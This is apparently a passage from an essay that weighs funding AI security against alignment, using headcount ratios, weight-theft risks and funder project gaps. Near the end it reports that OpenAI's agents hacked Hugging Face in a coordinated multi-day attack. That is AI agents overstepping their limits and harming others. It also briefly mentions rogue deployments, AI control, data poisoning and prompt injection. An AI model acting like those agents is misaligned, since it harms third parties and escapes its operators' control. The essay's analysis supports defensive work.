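The argument is about where the next person or dollar should go. It doesn't imply that people who already work on alignment should switch, and its main advocates don't ask them to. Chaver wants more people in security "on the margin" and doesn't propose cutting alignment research. She mostly addresses founders, security engineers, hardware specialists and people who write standards.

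Ladish calls for an "all-hands-on-deck moment" in AI security, but he too asks for more resources and doesn't suggest taking them from alignment. Alignment could still lose resources if, as he guesses, the highest level of security would take a third of an AI company's budget. A company that found the money by cutting every department equally would cut its alignment team by almost a third.

Moving an alignment researcher has a cost that recruiting an outsider doesn't. Suppose that the two fields are equally important and tractable, that returns are logarithmic, and that an average alignment researcher who switches is *f* times as productive in security as the people already there. Alignment loses 1/604 and security gains *f*/50, so the move helps only if

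*f* > 50/604 ≈ 0.08

Most researchers could probably reach the 8% threshold. But if the security field has 250 FTEs, counting some company staff, and progress follows the square root of headcount, the threshold rises to 64% (the square root of 250/604). A theorist who has never secured a network would probably fall short of that for years, while someone who designs ways to monitor untrusted AI might reach it quickly.

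The ratio between the two fields is most useful to funders and to people who could do either kind of work. It hardly matters for a network engineer who would otherwise work at a bank. She probably couldn't do alignment research, so her moving into AI security wouldn't take a researcher away from alignment.

### Chaver's other reasons

Chaver illustrates how few people work on security with a graph of technical AI safety researchers by area. She says she didn't compile it and doesn't think the data are comprehensive, but she doesn't name the source. A similar chart that came with the 2025 count of 604 FTEs a few months earlier is an obvious candidate, though the match is unconfirmed. If it is the same chart, its bar for security represents 21 FTEs who do quite different work from her shortlist, so it would be poor support for her estimate.

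She also argues that security problems are well defined and that many of the techniques already exist, so a newcomer can make concrete progress, whereas much other technical safety work is more speculative. This is true of some projects on the shortlist. One project in *Key problems in AI infrastructure* is to draft a plan for responding to a rogue AI, and an experienced incident responder would know where to start because the plan would be modelled on incident response guidance from NIST, the American standards agency.

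Other questions in the same guide are much more open, such as how to recognise a rogue deployment in progress, or how little computing power an attacker would need to do existential harm. Both concern rogue deployments, the area where Chaver found the fewest contributors. The most neglected work on the shortlist may therefore be some of the least well defined, which makes combining her two arguments risky.

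Chaver also argues that security depends less than interpretability on how AI systems work. A lock on a file works whatever the file contains, so security work could still be useful if something else replaces today's language models. She adds that people whose chosen problem proves intractable can move fairly easily to another on the shortlist, because the techniques overlap.

### The objections she lists

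Chaver also lists arguments against working on security, and calls them reasonable. One is that a superintelligent system would get past any defence, so everyone should work on alignment. The best answer is that defences might hold against the weaker systems that come first, and developers could use those systems, or the extra time, to make progress on alignment. This won't persuade anyone who expects AI to go from controllable to superintelligent within months.

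Security may also be intractable because it costs too much or because attackers can manipulate people. In 2022 the hacking group Lapsus$ stole source code and the usernames and passwords of 71,000 employees from the chipmaker Nvidia. Ladish says the group got in by tricking people, without advanced hacking tools.

In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, replies with cases where security has worked. He says states have kept nuclear weapons safe from theft while keeping them ready for use, and a few organisations routinely protect the private keys on which secure web connections depend. He accepts that both are easier to guard than a whole AI company, whose code and staff change constantly. He would concentrate on protecting model weights, because algorithmic secrets are too easy to remember and pass on.

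Better security could also concentrate power or provoke a pre-emptive strike. A state that could neither match nor steal a rival's model might attack the data centre. Ladish also worries about concentrated power, since his own proposal gives governments a large role, and he wants safeguards that hold them accountable. Leaving weights easy to steal might reassure a rival state, but it would also leave them open to criminals and terrorists. This is a reason for at least enough security to stop those weaker attackers, but a much weaker reason for trying to stop the most capable states.

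It is harder for Chaver to answer the objection that some even smaller fields matter at least as much, because the objection uses her own method. For example, the 2025 count put only 11 FTEs in AI control, though control overlaps with her category of using untrusted AI. Anyone who prioritizes security because few people work on it needs another reason not to choose a smaller field.

### Does "no new science" mean tractable?

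Ladish relies less on headcounts than on tractability. He considers protecting model weights one of the most tractable problems in AI safety because, unlike alignment, it doesn't require any new fundamental science. Engineers already know how to write secure code and build secure hardware, and much of the work is applying that knowledge to very complicated systems. Some new engineering would still be necessary. Many phones have a separate chip that protects encryption even if an attacker takes over the rest of the phone, and he thinks engineers could develop something similar to guard weights in data centres.

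If he is right, this supports the claim that extra people would help, which the counts can't show. But people can fail to protect something even when they know the science. In one of his own examples, the United States spent more than $50 billion on the intellectual property behind the F-35 fighter and had strong reason to guard it, but Chinese hackers stole many of the designs by breaking into less secure companies in the supply chain and working their way inwards. More basic science would probably not have prevented this. AI companies also depend on many suppliers, so the comparison suggests that securing model weights could be scientifically easy and still very hard in practice.

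Ladish doesn't think more engineers would be enough, either. He wants a partnership in which governments help to screen staff and test defences with their own hackers, who are better than any a company can hire. Tech companies would contribute most of the defensive skill. An independent researcher can't do the government's part, so the next person hired with charitable money might achieve less than the small headcount suggests, unless they work on persuading governments to join.

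### The projects that funders can't find

Coefficient Giving's *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, a recruitment post apparently from late 2025, lists missing projects instead of counting people. Two of its examples come from AI information security:

- software that would let a company carry out almost all of its model development and deployment in a confidential computing environment, which keeps data hidden even from whoever runs the machine
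- router software that would make companies better at detecting and blocking attempts to smuggle out weights

A footnote adds that some of the listed gaps already receive some attention, though not at the scale or sophistication the funder wants. These examples are better evidence that extra people would help than a headcount is, because they describe what those people would build. A grantmaker can investigate whether a particular team could build it and whether companies would use it.

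Coefficient Giving attributes most of the gaps to a lack of promising applications. It therefore sometimes designs a project itself, looks for a founder and persuades that person to take the money, which takes much more staff time than reviewing applications. It reported in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that it had closed a call for proposals to free staff for this work. In September 2026, it still named staff time as the main limit on its impact.

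Treating "the next person or dollar" as a single thing is misleading. If good projects lack founders, another $10 million for security could go unspent, while one capable founder could put $10 million to use. Coefficient Giving's recruiter, who does no technical work, might then do more for security than an extra donor.

### Would companies pay anyway?

AI companies have strong commercial reasons to protect their models, so outside money for security may replace their own spending. If a foundation spends $5 million on a network monitor that a company would otherwise have built a year later, the foundation buys one year of earlier protection, and the company has $5 million to spend on something else, perhaps a more capable model.

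The best answer is to fund security work that companies wouldn't. Ladish doesn't expect commercial incentives to produce SL5, and Brundage gives two reasons why companies underinvest. A company may lose no customers over a theft that never becomes public, even though the theft harms national security. And a company that invents a better defence bears the whole cost but shares the benefit with others. Governments often pay for such research, and Brundage wants them and philanthropists to fund two things in particular.

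One is confidential computing, where he says existing features don't work at the size of the largest models and haven't been tested enough against serious attackers. The other is a public library of secure designs that let employees use and fine-tune a model without being able to copy it. Both would help many companies. A grant for one company's ordinary network monitoring would be much more likely to replace money the company would have spent anyway.

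Chaver is enthusiastic about start-ups because they have to persuade customers to adopt their products, but notes that what customers want now can be far from SL5. A start-up that sells what AI companies will buy today may never build the defences that most need outside funding.

### Is the shortage one of experience?

Perhaps so few people work on AI security because few are able to. Chaver thinks the field needs people who know AI hardware and infrastructure in depth, as well as mid-career engineers. *Key problems in AI infrastructure* also calls for experience of building SL5 environments, although RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 wasn't yet possible for AI. People who have protected classified systems may have similar experience, but there can't be many looking for work. If experience is the constraint, adding twenty graduates would increase the headcount by 40% but progress by much less.

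*Ten AI safety projects I'd like people to work on*, a list by a grantmaker, suggests getting round this with a programme that teaches security engineers with at least a few years of experience about the particular problems of AI. This seems the best answer, because it draws on a much larger profession and doesn't have to turn beginners into experts. It is also an argument against moving alignment researchers into security, since most of them lack that experience.

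Hiring from the AI companies wouldn't fully solve the problem. Ladish thinks the best defensive engineers mostly work at technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. Coefficient Giving believes that many people at frontier AI companies could have more impact by starting their own projects. If an engineer leaves a company's security team to found a non-profit, the count of outside organisations goes up by one, but the field gains no engineers. The move might still be worthwhile if her tools later protect several companies.

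### Would strict security slow safety research?

Much current safety research involves testing the newest models, training them in different ways and looking for holes in the systems that monitor them. Strict security would delay this work, as it would any research, and would also limit who could run such experiments and how much help they could get from the latest AI systems. If strict security made the 90 company researchers in the 2025 count 20% less productive, technical safety would lose 18 FTEs of work. That would cancel much of the benefit of adding, say, 20 people to security.

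Security would slow capabilities research as well, though it might slow safety research more. Brundage's better answer is that almost nobody needs direct access to the weights, even inside an AI company. Researchers can send a model questions, and sometimes train it further, through an interface that never reveals the weights. A model with a trillion parameters takes up a few terabytes. If the data centre let out only 10 gigabytes a day, a thief would need 200 days to copy a two-terabyte model, while ordinary text answers could leave with little delay. Brundage would also reserve the strictest protection for the few models that need it.

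This works less well for interpretability. Researchers who study what happens inside a model may need to export large amounts of internal data, which a guard could find hard to distinguish from stolen weights. They might have to work inside the secure environment or study weaker models. Someone planning to expand security should account for these limits on interpretability research, even if the protection justifies them.

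### Would it crowd out work on insecure models?

People who study attacks on the models themselves worry instead that funders and officials may come to think of "AI security" as stopping foreign states from stealing from AI companies, and so neglect the hospitals and businesses that use insecure models. A company could guard its weights perfectly and still sell a model that obeys instructions hidden in an email, or one that an attacker has corrupted through its training data. Treating AI as a national asset could also encourage secrecy and haste.

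Chaver's figures provide part of an answer, since she counts more contributors to red-teaming than to her entire shortlist. The shortlist also includes protection against corrupted training data, so it covers some work on the models themselves. And a data centre engineer who joins the field usually wouldn't have worked on prompt injection instead.

However, her count doesn't show whom the red-teamers protect. Most could be testing a developer's own products, leaving few to help the organisations that install those products. A funder can reduce the risk that one kind of work crowds out the other by giving each its own budget. Under a single budget for "AI security", one could grow at the other's expense without anyone noticing.

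### What 2026 changed

Ratios based on 2025 counts leave out large changes on both sides. Coefficient Giving's commitments for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding are on course to almost triple in 2026. They include the $160 million for Resolution and $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Alignment has clearly gained a lot of money, though some of the increase may have gone to security and fieldbuilding.

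How a single grant is classified can change the comparison. Redwood Research is due to receive more than $70 million, and its work on AI control could count as either safety or security. If it counts as safety, the grants to Redwood and Resolution total at least $230 million for safety and nothing for security. If it counts as security, safety receives about 2.3 times as much as security.

Companies have also moved staff towards security. Anthropic began lending about 150 product engineers to security and related work in April, before OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, so the hack can't have prompted the move. The table shows how such changes would affect the ratio. Doubling safety staff and making the move permanent are hypothetical scenarios.

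| Change since the 2025 counts | Safety FTEs | Security FTEs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 604 | 50 | 12.1 |
| Safety grows by 21% | 731 | 50 | 14.6 |
| Safety doubles | 1,208 | 50 | 24.2 |
| Anthropic's loan adds 13 security FTEs | 604 | 63 | 9.6 |
| Safety doubles and 150 engineers move permanently | 1,208 | 200 | 6.0 |
| The same, with 500 existing company security staff included | 1,208 | 700 | 1.7 |

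When the safety field doubles in size, security appears twice as neglected, even though an extra security engineer would achieve as much as before. The ratio rises because the next alignment researcher would achieve less, which is true only if returns in alignment diminish as the formula assumes.

Adding the reassigned engineers to a count of 50 is also inconsistent, because that count leaves out most of the security staff the companies already had. If it included an assumed 500 of them, 13 more FTEs would barely change the ratio. The loan was temporary, so its contribution should disappear from the following year's count. The engineers were hardening one company's existing systems, so they probably did little to supply the shared tools that Coefficient Giving had found missing.

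The hack of Hugging Face may have strengthened the argument for security more than any change in staffing has. It showed that AI agents could coordinate an attack lasting several days, which makes it more important to learn how to contain them, even if headcounts have not changed.
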